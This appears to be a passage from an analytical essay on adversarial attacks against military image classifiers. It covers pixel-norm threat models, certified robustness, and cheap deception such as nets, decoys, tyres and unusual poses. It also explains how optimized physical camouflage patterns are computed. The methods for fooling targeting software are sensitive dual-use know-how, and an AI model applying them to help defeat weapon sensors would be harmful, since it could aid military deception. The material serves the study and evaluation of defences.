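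The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the attacker may make. Suppose one camera took all the tank photographs in a training set and left a stripe on each that shifts the brightness by two steps. The stripe would be useful because it predicts the label, but if $\Delta$ allows changes of eight steps, an attacker could erase or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including fragile ones like this stripe.

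To test whether standard data contains such features, the researchers built a training set in which little else predicted the label. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a class at random, added a computed change of L2 size at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network return that class, and stored the altered image under that label. The set looked mislabelled throughout to a person, who might see a picture of a ship labelled "dog". A new network trained on it still got 63.3% of unaltered, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing.

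Traces of the original objects might have helped a little, so a stricter version of the experiment gave every picture of one class the label of the next class in the list. A network that learned to recognize the visible objects would then give wrong answers on the real test. The new network still scored 43.7%, so the faint changes must have carried information that also holds for ordinary photographs.

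The researchers also tried the reverse. They started from unrelated images and adjusted them until an adversarially trained network responded to each as it would to a given training image. This kept the features that network used and made the others uninformative. An ordinary training run on these pictures produced a partly robust network:

| How the network learned | Unaltered images | L2 limit 0.25 | L2 limit 0.5 |
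|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The last two rows differ only in which network guided the rebuilding. Much of the vulnerability therefore comes from what a network can learn from the images, not only from the training method.

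The same account explains why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from similar images are likely to pick up the same faint patterns, and a change that reverses those patterns misleads both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the strictly relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. An army with only a stand-in for a missile's software could exploit this transfer if the stand-in had learned from similar images.

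Some adversarial examples do not fit the account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that do not transfer and that a new network cannot learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the hidden features are generally useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates brittle features that are entangled with visible patterns from those that are artefacts of the dataset. The difference between bugs and artefacts matters for a weapon because retraining may remove a bug by accident, but a new network trained on the same images will probably learn the same artefact again.

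The pixel test finds faint features that people would reject, but it can miss conspicuous ones, because whether a feature is robust depends on which changes are in $\Delta$. A tennis ball is large and bright, and no change of eight brightness steps per pixel can remove it. The model that recognizes dogs by their tennis balls could therefore pass the pixel test. So could a tank classifier that relies on sand-coloured paint, even though the crew could defeat it by painting the tank green.

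### What a certified radius guarantees

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls for a stated threat model even in research with no security purpose, and a pixel limit provides one. However, running attacks is an unreliable way to test a defence against that threat model. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. Certified defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof of robustness.

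Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain such a proof for a network of any size. Their method adds Gaussian noise of scale $s$ to many copies of the image, has the network label each copy, and returns the most frequent label. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and count every other label as a vote against it. If $p_A$ is above one half, the winner stays the same under every change whose L2 size is below the certified radius

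$$R=s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The proof uses the flat boundary again. Changing the image by $\delta$ moves all the noisy copies, and some may cross into another label's region. The winning label loses the most votes when the boundary is flat and at right angles to $\delta$. Its share then drops to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/s\big)$, which reaches one half when the change has size $R$. Because this is the worst case for any boundary shape, the proof needs no assumptions about the network. With $s$ at 0.25 and 99% of the votes, the radius $R$ is 0.58.

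In practice, a computer has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Their best network at a radius of 0.5 gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of the test images, and their best at a radius of 3.0 did so for 12%. Both networks again lost some ordinary accuracy, which was 67% for the first and 44% for the second.

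These radii are small by physical standards. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, random sensor noise of one brightness step per value has an L2 length of about 1.5, three times the radius of 0.5. The voting still works well under such noise because it already averages over much more noise than that, but the certificate does not cover every change of that length. The painted patch from the earlier example had an L2 length of 11.2, nearly four times the largest radius above.

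Cohen and colleagues also proved that the votes cannot support a wider guarantee, because for any change larger than the certified radius, some classifier with the same votes would change its answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later adaptations of the method to regions of other shapes. But to certify a classifier against camouflage nets, someone would first have to define mathematically every image that a netted tank can produce. Mangal and colleagues hold that similarity of meaning cannot be formalized, and consider this a reason to keep using norms.

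Pixel norms are justified as a research tool because they let two laboratories agree on whether a method works and let a developer notice when a software update has made a classifier more brittle. But a proof that a classifier withstands faint pixel changes is not evidence that it withstands camouflage nets. A commander would learn more from a rough estimate based on a field trial with real nets.

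### When failing a weak attacker is enough

Containment needs no theory of features. Gilmer and colleagues state the principle in passing, that a more powerful attacker "can always mimic a weaker one". Let $S$ be an action space, $a(x)$ the image that results from move $a$, and $A_S$ the robust accuracy against an attacker who may choose any move in $S$:

$$A_S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big],\qquad\qquad S\subseteq T\ \Rightarrow\ A_T\le A_S.$$

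When an attacker has more moves to choose from, the classifier's worst-case accuracy can only stay the same or fall. If a classifier scores 0% when the attacker may change each pixel by up to eight steps, it also scores 0% when the limit is twenty. The same holds for the film pirate, whose permitted changes include invisible ones.

The premise of norm-bounded attacks fails for a tank crew. Mangal and colleagues report the objection that the norm-bounded attacker is both too weak, because real attackers face no such limit, and too strong, because it needs complete control over the input. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023), a survey and benchmark for aerial and satellite images, states that digital perturbations lose their effect in the physical world because imaging devices cannot pick up such faint patterns.

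Each threat model allows changes that the other does not, so a result under one does not guarantee any particular result under the other. The classifier that relies on a faint camera stripe could score 0% in the pixel test and still recognize every tank the crew repaints, while the one that relies on sand-coloured paint could do well in that test and fail as soon as the crew paints a tank green.

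Some physical changes are also small pixel-norm perturbations. A film of dust, a slightly different batch of paint or a small change in sunlight may alter every pixel by only a few intensity levels, and a failure under such a change would count against the classifier in both tests. But the usual attack searches for whichever permitted change raises the loss most, and the pattern it finds will rarely look like dust. To test for failures in this overlap, a tester would have to restrict the search to small changes that dust, paint and light can produce, which would make the test a physical threat model with a tight limit on pixel changes.

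The argument does apply if the developer's worst case includes an intruder on the data link. The enemy can then edit pixels as well as use paint, so a classifier that fails the pixel test fails in the worst case, regardless of how it performs in the field.

### Training for the test

The main objection to the diagnostic view is that a symptom loses its value once developers train models to suppress it. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness itself as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful when people optimize for it. They observed that the best solutions to the norm-bounded problem essentially optimized the benchmark score directly. An example is the digit network that resisted small changes but did no better on noisy images.

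The test can also be uninformative for classifiers that were not trained to resist it. When Mei and colleagues ran AutoAttack on such classifiers of aerial scenes, all fell below 0.05% accuracy, so the test could not show which was most reliable. Weaker attacks did separate them, but the ranking differed from the one in simulated bad weather. Swin-T came first in simulated fog, rain and snow but was not among the top five under a ten-step pixel attack. A buyer choosing between these networks for poor weather would have learned more from the fog test.

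Defenders of pixel-norm tests can reply that training a network for them changes more than its score. Adversarial training improved average performance on Ford's benchmark of image damage, even though the training had not included most of those types of damage. It also changes which features a network uses, as the rebuilt images of Ilyas and colleagues show. One remedy for Goodhart's law is then to hold back whole families of image transformations during training and use them only for evaluation, as Gilmer and colleagues themselves suggest. If a network does well on those too, its pixel score probably reflects a real improvement.

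On this reply, the value of the pixel test depends on an empirical question, which is how well a good score predicts success on tests the developer did not train for. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people with four ImageNet networks adversarially trained with a limit of 4/255. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, with one answering "military plane", for instance, and the other "garbage truck". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

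On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority view of other participants predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The networks' figures look worse than they are, because the two networks in each pair gave opposite answers, which guaranteed an average of about 50%. The results do show that none of the four networks was consistently closer to people than the others.

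The fairer comparison involves 17 other robust networks that were not used to create the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A substantial gap therefore remained between networks and people despite the networks' robustness to small changes. The comparison covered only robust networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training had narrowed the gap. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work with small images suggesting that it can. In that work, people tended to side with the robust networks when robust and ordinary networks disagreed.

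Other recent work examines changes in the surroundings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls for researchers to look beyond norm-bounded changes to natural variation in lighting, weather and camera defects, which adversarial robustness research has not yet studied thoroughly. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) examines training data with a misleading correlation, such as a background that accompanies the object in 95% of cases. Earlier research had found that adversarial training can make a model less reliable when that correlation disappears. The 2026 paper also finds this conflict, but shows that small adversarial changes can instead improve reliability, depending on how strong the correlation is and how easily the model can tell the features apart.

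Suppose that 95% of the tanks in a training set stand in woodland. Small pixel changes cannot remove anything as large and conspicuous as trees, so adversarial training might teach the classifier to rely on them more than on the finer details of the vehicle. Its robust accuracy could rise while it became worse at recognizing a tank in a village street. An enemy could exploit that weakness without any computation by parking in the street.

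## The argument that ordinary deception is the main threat

A vehicle crew can defeat a classifier by parking in a village street, without computing an optimized attack. Some researchers expect most battlefield deception to be this simple, because an enemy picks the cheapest means that works. Zhang and colleagues at RAND take this view of attacks meant to hide military equipment. They judge that optimized attacks threaten US systems less than academic research implies, and that older techniques are often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

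The cost argument can be written as a comparison. Let $V$ be the value to an army of hiding one vehicle. An ordinary disguise costs $c_d$ and works with probability $q_d$, and an optimized pattern costs $c_o$ and works with probability $q_o$. The pattern is worth its extra cost only if

$$(q_o-q_d)\,V>c_o-c_d.$$

If a camouflage net already fools a classifier 80% of the time, a perfect adversarial pattern would add only 20 percentage points, and the army would have to pay for engineers, a stand-in model and trials to develop it. The net requires no knowledge of the enemy's software and may also fool a person who reviews the image. Zhang and colleagues argue that an army that can transmit false radar signals may be able to hide objects from both analysts and software, so it has no reason to limit itself to noise that fools only software.

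### Attackers who guess

Much of the evidence about what attackers choose comes from cybercrime. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or the gradient calculations behind the standard pixel attack.

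They also examined a security company's detector for phishing sites, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past an unseen detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

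This evidence has gaps. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would have missed an optimized page that the detector confidently passed. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Later papers, including Smith and Ingram and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), cite this work for the same point, but those citations add no independent evidence. A state protecting a bomber also has far more at stake than a criminal protecting a web page, so $V$ in the inequality above is larger and an expensive pattern is easier to justify.

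### RAND's voice experiment

In a RAND study, Zhang and colleagues directly compared optimized and crude methods, but on audio rather than images. In their scenario, an enemy transmits voice messages and wants to stop US software from identifying the speaker. They altered Mandarin recordings of 100 speakers in four ways and measured how often a neural network still identified the right person.

| Change to the recording | Speaker correctly identified |
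|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimized attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second in a digital recording. Reducing it by 10%, a change people could not hear, made identification significantly worse.

The comparison is less fair than it looks because the optimized attack was not computed to fool the speaker-identification network. It adds faint noise computed to make a speech-to-text program transcribe a sentence the attacker chose. RAND used it to turn "we plan on retreating" into "continue forward". The 70% therefore measures how well an attack on one task carries over to another. RAND calls this the best case for the attacker, who knows everything about the model and inserts the noise digitally, but the best case would have been an attack computed on the speaker-identification network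 itself. RAND mentions one attack designed for such systems, FAKEBOB, which succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when its developers played it over the air. Over-the-air tests usually take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

The crude methods also have drawbacks for the attacker. A statistical analysis clearly separated the quiet, noisy and resampled recordings from one another, but the optimized ones were much harder to identify. The defender could also convert every recording to the same low sampling rate before analysing it.

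For image classifiers, the experiment supports only the conclusion that an ordinary change people barely notice can harm a network more than a pattern computed for a different network. The earlier result with JPEG compression suggests that image classifiers have similar weaknesses. But the enemy in RAND's scenario controls the entire signal before sending it, while a tank crew cannot choose the resolution or compression of the camera that observes it. The percentages also don't measure how camouflage nets would compare with printed patterns.

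### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Turning an object is one of the simplest ways to change its picture. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 objects, including 20 vehicles, against a plain background. Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, correctly named 83% of ordinary views. When they turned and moved the objects at random, the network's median accuracy across the objects was 3.09%.

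The second figure exaggerates the problem for a battlefield because it includes overturned buses and objects so near or far that a person might also struggle to recognize them. The ordinary views turned each upright object through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees, and classifiers could usually still recognize a truck that faced another way. Tilt seems to matter more, and a drone overhead sees a vehicle at an unusual tilt even if the crew does nothing.

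Alcorn and colleagues also started from random poses that the network recognized and changed one angle at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 10 degrees for a turn to the side and 8 degrees for a tilt forwards or backwards. Many of these starting poses were themselves unusual, so the result does not mean that a normal side view fails after a 10-degree turn.

When the researchers looked for poses that would produce a particular wrong label, a gradient-based search succeeded in a median of 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. Even random search required testing poses on the network to see which ones worked, so it does not quite count as ordinary deception.

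An army that only wants to hide may not need that access. Poses that Inception-v3 confidently mislabelled also fooled two other ImageNet networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, 99.9% and 99.4% of the time, and an object detector 75.5% of the time. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence that the poses transfer, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10.1% of its errors, so an army could not rely on a pose to produce a chosen label in unfamiliar software.

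Retraining AlexNet on unusual poses reduced its error on the same objects to 6.7%, but its error on different objects from the same classes was still 89.2%. A developer who retrained on one model of truck could therefore have a classifier that fails on another.

Newer models do better. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, report that EfficientNet, a strong vision network, failed on 14.5% of random poses, though in a different test from Alcorn's. They then showed rotated objects to people and to other models, with two labels to choose from. People with unlimited time chose correctly in 98.9% of cases, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in 97.7%. The best of five vision-only networks scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were in the test because EfficientNet had misclassified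 them. On the others, the best vision-only network scored 82%.

More recent tests mostly measure whether a model can judge rotation, rather than whether it can name a rotated object. In *RotBench* (2025), only the stronger models could identify a photograph as upside down. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models correctly detected whether an object had turned 84.2% of the time, but scored close to chance on how far. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could recognize a scene from a new viewpoint. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time when the view had not changed, but only 31% of the time after a turn of at least 45 degrees (chance was 25%). When the wrong answers were easier to rule out, its score rose to 55%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 39% to 85%.

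A model that fails these tests may still recognize a tilted tank, so failing them does not show that the weakness found in 2018 persists. Gemini's score suggests that large models can mostly overcome that weakness. But a missile with little computing power may have to carry a smaller network, closer to the ones that scored 70%.

### A cardboard box and a load of tyres

Writers often cite two military cases to show how effective simple tricks can be. In the first, US Marines evaded a person detector developed under Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) takes the story from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official. Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines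 tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

If the story is accurate, the deception had a clear effect, since the system detected none of the Marines. But the story is one official's recollection of one trial, and it doesn't include how often the system detected people who walked normally. The system had learned from only six days of walking, and Scharre cautioned that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. If the same Marines had supplied the training data, they knew more about the detector than an enemy normally would.

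The trick would probably not have fooled a person. According to Root, the Marines under the box were audibly giggling, and a sentry would have wondered why a box was moving. The case is therefore evidence that ordinary deception needs no computation, but not that it also fools human reviewers.

The second case is from the war in Ukraine. In 2023, satellite images showed Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres on their wings. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has not explained the tyres. Some observers suggested they were physical protection against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that they were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored images of the target.

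The article treats a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation. Moore said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The remark is good evidence that a senior US official took the tactic seriously, but it is about models in general and does not identify a missile that missed because of tyres. An earlier article, The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack*, called the tactic's effectiveness unknown. A seeker that matches stored images need not contain a learned classifier, and if it works in infrared, the tyres may matter because they change the aircraft's heat pattern.

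### Why a decoy does not fit the pixel test

Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. Such decoys are hard to fit into the norm-bounded definition, which assumes an original image $x$ whose label stays true after the attack. An inflatable tank, for example, is a new object with its own true label, so it is unclear what $x$ should be.

Suppose $x$ is a picture of the field before the decoy arrived. The decoy, like the painted patch in the earlier example, changes many pixels by far more than the usual limit, so the test excludes it.

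Now suppose $x$ is a picture of a real tank in the same place. A very good decoy could produce an image within 8/255 of $x$, even though the correct label for the decoy is not "tank". In the pixel test, every image within this limit is assigned the same correct label as $x$. Improving a classifier on the test would therefore make it more likely to call the decoy a tank, and a classifier guaranteed to return "tank" for every image within the limit would certainly do so.

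Decoys also force the developer to decide what a correct label is. A list such as tank, truck and bus has no entry for an inflatable tank. If the testers label objects by appearance, "tank" is the right answer, so a decoy that fools the classifier counts as a correct classification. If they label objects by military value, the same answer is an error, sometimes an unavoidable one. When 100 real tanks and 50 decoys look identical to the sensor, a third of the objects labelled as tanks will be decoys, however good the classifier is. Only other information, such as heat, movement or a second sensor, can reduce that share.

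This also limits how cheap a decoy can be. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough and that decoys must imitate the signature and behaviour of the real aircraft. It is unclear how much such a decoy costs relative to an optimized pattern. RAND's low estimate of the danger from optimized attacks does not resolve this, because Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide objects and left decoys for future work.

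### When a robust model is worth buying

The cost argument applies to defenders as well. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that most companies do not need robust models, because attacks are unlikely or because measures outside the model deal with them better. They extend the kind of weighing that Goodfellow proposed by including the cost of each error. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and $k$ the cost of an error under attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust model makes only its usual errors. Leaving training costs aside, their equation implies that the robust model pays if

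$$z<\frac{k\,p\,A}{1-p+k\,p}.$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to $z<pA$. Raff and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Robust training can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. But if an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the robust model is worth using even at 86.3% accuracy. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, for example in fraud, and that robust models may then be worthwhile.

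A weapon is likely to be such an exception, since an error could waste a missile or kill civilians. The share of attacks also depends heavily on what counts as an attack. Enemy forces may try in some way to deceive the classifier about almost every vehicle, while the share of images with edited pixels may be close to zero. The same formula could therefore justify giving up a lot for resistance to nets and decoys and almost nothing for resistance to pixel changes.

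### Combined attacks and identical copies

An army can combine ordinary and optimized methods. If it is already going to paint its vehicles or buy nets, it can have a computed pattern printed on them for only the extra cost of the pattern. By the containment principle, an attacker who can use both methods is at least as dangerous as one who can use only the better of the two. Evidence that nets work well is therefore not evidence that a weapon is safe from patterned nets.

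A further objection is that finding one error in a missile's software can protect many vehicles. If three human observers each have a 30% chance of missing a disguised tank, and their errors are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. Three missiles with the same software and nearly the same view are likely to make the same error, so all three could miss it close to 30% of the time. This makes it more attractive to invest in finding an error. Suppose a research effort costs as much as five tanks and raises each tank's chance of escaping by 5 percentage points. If printing costs nothing, the effort pays for itself once it covers more than 100 tanks, so a large army could find it worthwhile even if a single crew would not.

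Ordinary tricks can also be reused. If tyres confuse one seeker, they should confuse every seeker with the same software, and the trick required no paid research. But identical software also lets the defender fix every copy at once. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing a software update only hours. Moore was less optimistic, warning that if retraining took six months, the enemy could replace the tyres with something else the next day.

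The kind of deception partly determines how fast the defender can respond. A decoy that draws fire can give the defender examples for retraining, but a vehicle that stays hidden provides none, and the defender may not learn that the classifier has failed.

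## What paint, nets, pose and sensors allow an attacker to do

An army hiding a vehicle faces the same physical limits whether it uses an ordinary net or an optimized pattern. It can change the vehicle and the ground around it but not the camera, and it usually has to make these changes before it knows where the camera will be. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, consider this the more realistic threat model. To compute robust accuracy under this model, a tester has to specify what the attacker controls in the scene, what else varies, and how the sensor turns the scene into an image.

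### From scene variables to pixels

Let $a$ be everything the attacker decides about the scene, such as the paint, the net and the parking place. The action space $S$ contains every choice of $a$ that the attacker's materials and budget allow. Let $c$ be the conditions the attacker does not set, such as the look angle and the weather. The sensor is a function $g$ that turns $a$ and $c$ into an image, and the classifier $f$ returns the label $f(g(a,c))$.

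| Scene variable | Who sets it | What limits or changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and printed patterns | Attacker | Printable colours, size and curvature of panels |
| Nets and covers | Attacker | Weight, folds, wind, the crew's need to drive and fight |
| Heat | Attacker, in part | Engine, sunshine, spread of heat through the surface |
| Radar reflectors | Attacker | Number, size and position |
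| Pose and placement | Attacker | Terrain and the vehicle's task |
| Look angle and range | Weapon and its operator | Flight path |
| Weather and daylight | Nobody | Season, time of day |
| Sensor noise | Nobody, unless the enemy jams | Quality of the sensor, amount of light |

In this model, the attacker never sets pixel values directly. Changing one paint colour changes thousands of pixels together, by amounts that depend on the sun and the look angle. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017) examined how much this limits an attacker. Finding physical settings that would reproduce successful pixel attacks proved very difficult. Attacks computed directly on the physical settings succeeded less often than pixel attacks and often needed conspicuous changes. Changing the orientation of the surface worked best because the simulation allowed it to be adjusted separately at each point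 of the image. Lighting and material gave less control because they affect the whole object at once. A crew can bend a net, but with far less precision than the simulation allowed.

In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu (2018) proposed replacing pixel limits with limits on how far an attacker may change the lighting and geometry of a simulated scene. On a battlefield, daylight belongs among the conditions $c$, since a crew cannot change the sun's position. A single numerical limit is also hard to set because changes such as adding a metre of netting and tilting a vehicle by a degree have no common unit. A budget in money or working hours may therefore describe an army's limits better than a norm does.

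### Choosing before the picture or after it

In the usual pixel test, the attacker computes a separate change for each finished image. By then the look angle, the weather and even the sensor noise are fixed, so the attacker can account for them. But a tank crew paints the tank once, and the paint has to work in whatever image the sensor later takes.

Call someone who chooses separately for each picture a per-image attacker, and someone who must choose once, beforehand, a committed attacker. If both have the same action space $S$, the classifier's accuracies against them are

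$$A_{\text{per-image}}=\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\min_{a\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f(g(a,c))=y\big]\Big],\qquad A_{\text{committed}}=\min_{a\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[f(g(a,c))=y\big]\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_c$ is the average over the conditions the weapon will meet.

The classifier's accuracy is never lower against the committed attacker than against the per-image attacker. Under each condition, the classifier does at least as well against any fixed paint scheme in $S$ as against the per-image attacker's best move, because that attacker could have picked the same scheme. This remains true after averaging over the conditions, including for the committed attacker's best scheme, so $A_{\text{committed}}\ge A_{\text{per-image}}$.

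Suppose a drone is equally likely to see a truck's roof from directly above or at a slant. One roof pattern fools the classifier only from above, and another only at a slant. A per-image attacker picks the pattern that works for each image, so accuracy is 0%. A committed attacker has to paint one pattern on the truck, which fools the classifier half the time, so accuracy is 50%. Painting half of the trucks with each pattern does not help, since each pattern still works only half the time. If there were ten equally likely angles, each with its own pattern that worked only there, accuracy would be 0% against the per-image attacker and 90% against the committed one.

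The gap is smaller if one pattern works at several angles. It is also smaller if the crew can put different patterns on panels that face different ways, because the sensor then sees each pattern mostly from the direction it was meant for. The inequality shows one reason why a test that fits the attack to each picture can overstate the danger from paint. It does not rank a pixel test against a field trial, since a pixel attacker and a crew have different options.

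Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the size of this effect in a simulated city. They placed a 2-metre pattern on vehicles seen from above and attacked a segmentation model, which decides for every pixel what kind of object it belongs to. An attack succeeded if the model's outline of the vehicle no longer matched the true outline well enough. On 24 images, with full knowledge of the model, they obtained these success rates:

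| Colours allowed | A new pattern for each image | One pattern for all vehicles and views |
|---|---|---|
| Any pixel values | 100% | 58.3% |
| Printable colours and shapes only | 100% | 41.7% |

The attack lost 42 to 58 percentage points when one pattern had to work for everything, and at most 17 from the printing limits. With any pixel values allowed, a pattern fitted to one image also erased 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered, compared with 6.5% for the shared pattern. The comparison somewhat overstates the crew's disadvantage, because the shared pattern had to work on different vehicles as well as in different views. An army that printed a separate pattern for each type of truck would see a smaller drop. The per-image tests also left out simulated variation in printing and lighting, and the paper calls their results an upper bound, not a real attack.

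Attackers can sometimes still adapt to the sensor's view. A satellite follows a predictable orbit, so a crew may be able to work out its look angle in advance. A crew that hears a drone may have time to turn the vehicle. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a surface for use against thermal cameras, with a pattern that an electric signal can change within moments to suit the scene. Lemeire and colleagues describe research on similar surfaces that respond to incoming radar signals, but note that the technology is still developing. Adapting such a surface to the look angle requires knowing where the sensor is. A radar's transmissions reveal its direction, but an ordinary camera emits no signal to detect.

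### Optimizing for the average view

A committed attacker can look for one pattern that works reasonably well in many views. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the standard method, expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They wanted to explain why earlier adversarial examples often stopped working when the camera moved, and to show that this was not a fundamental obstacle.

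Let $x$ be the original pattern, $x'$ the altered one and $y'$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. A transformation $t$ turns the pattern into what the classifier receives, for instance by rotating it, darkening it and adding noise. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of such transformations and solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y'\mid t(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]<\varepsilon,$$

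where $P(y'\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label and $d$ measures the visible difference. At each step, a computer draws a batch of random views, works out how each colour in the pattern affects the wrong label's probability in those views, and adjusts the pattern in the direction that helps most on average. The method still has a perturbation limit, but it applies to the picture after the transformation. An army that does not mind conspicuous paint can drop it.

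For solid objects, the transformation includes rendering the object in 3D. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of the pattern's colours plus a constant, so the computer can calculate how each colour affects the image. Athalye and colleagues applied this to ten digital objects, choosing 20 wrong labels as targets for each. On average, the network returned the chosen wrong label in 83.4% of random views.

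They then printed a turtle and a baseball in colour on a 3D printer. Because they could not model the printer and camera exactly, they treated colour errors, lighting and camera noise as further random transformations. In 100 photographs of each object from many viewpoints, the network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% and the baseball as an espresso in 59%. It was correct in only 2% and 10%, respectively. A single fixed pattern can therefore fool a classifier from many angles, at least on small objects at close range when the attacker has white-box access.

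Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally needs larger changes to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling than to survive only a rotation of up to 30 degrees. If the attacker leaves fog out of $T$, the pattern may fail in fog, and if a tester leaves out steep angles, the measured accuracy does not apply to a missile that dives from above. As with the pixel attacks, a test based on this search gives only an upper bound on $A_{\text{committed}}$.

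A good average can conceal views in which the pattern fails. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, tested three patterns for cars that other researchers had optimized in this way, and found that all three failed at similar angles. They attribute this to the car's shape and to the parts that the patterns did not cover. Their own method concentrates on difficult views. If $L_i$ is a score that is high when the detector still finds the car in view $i$, the method in effect minimizes

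$$\tau\log\sum_i \exp\!\big(L_i/\tau\big),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much the worst views dominate. With two views that score 1 and 5, and $\tau=1$, the average is 3 but this expression is 5.02, so the attacker gains little by improving the view that already works.

Whether an army should care about the average or the worst view depends on how much control its opponent has over the viewing angle. If missiles arrive from random directions, the average matters. If the weapon can circle the truck from the earlier example and photograph it from both angles, at least one of the two pictures will produce the right label, whichever pattern the crew painted. The weapon would still need a rule for selecting which picture to use.

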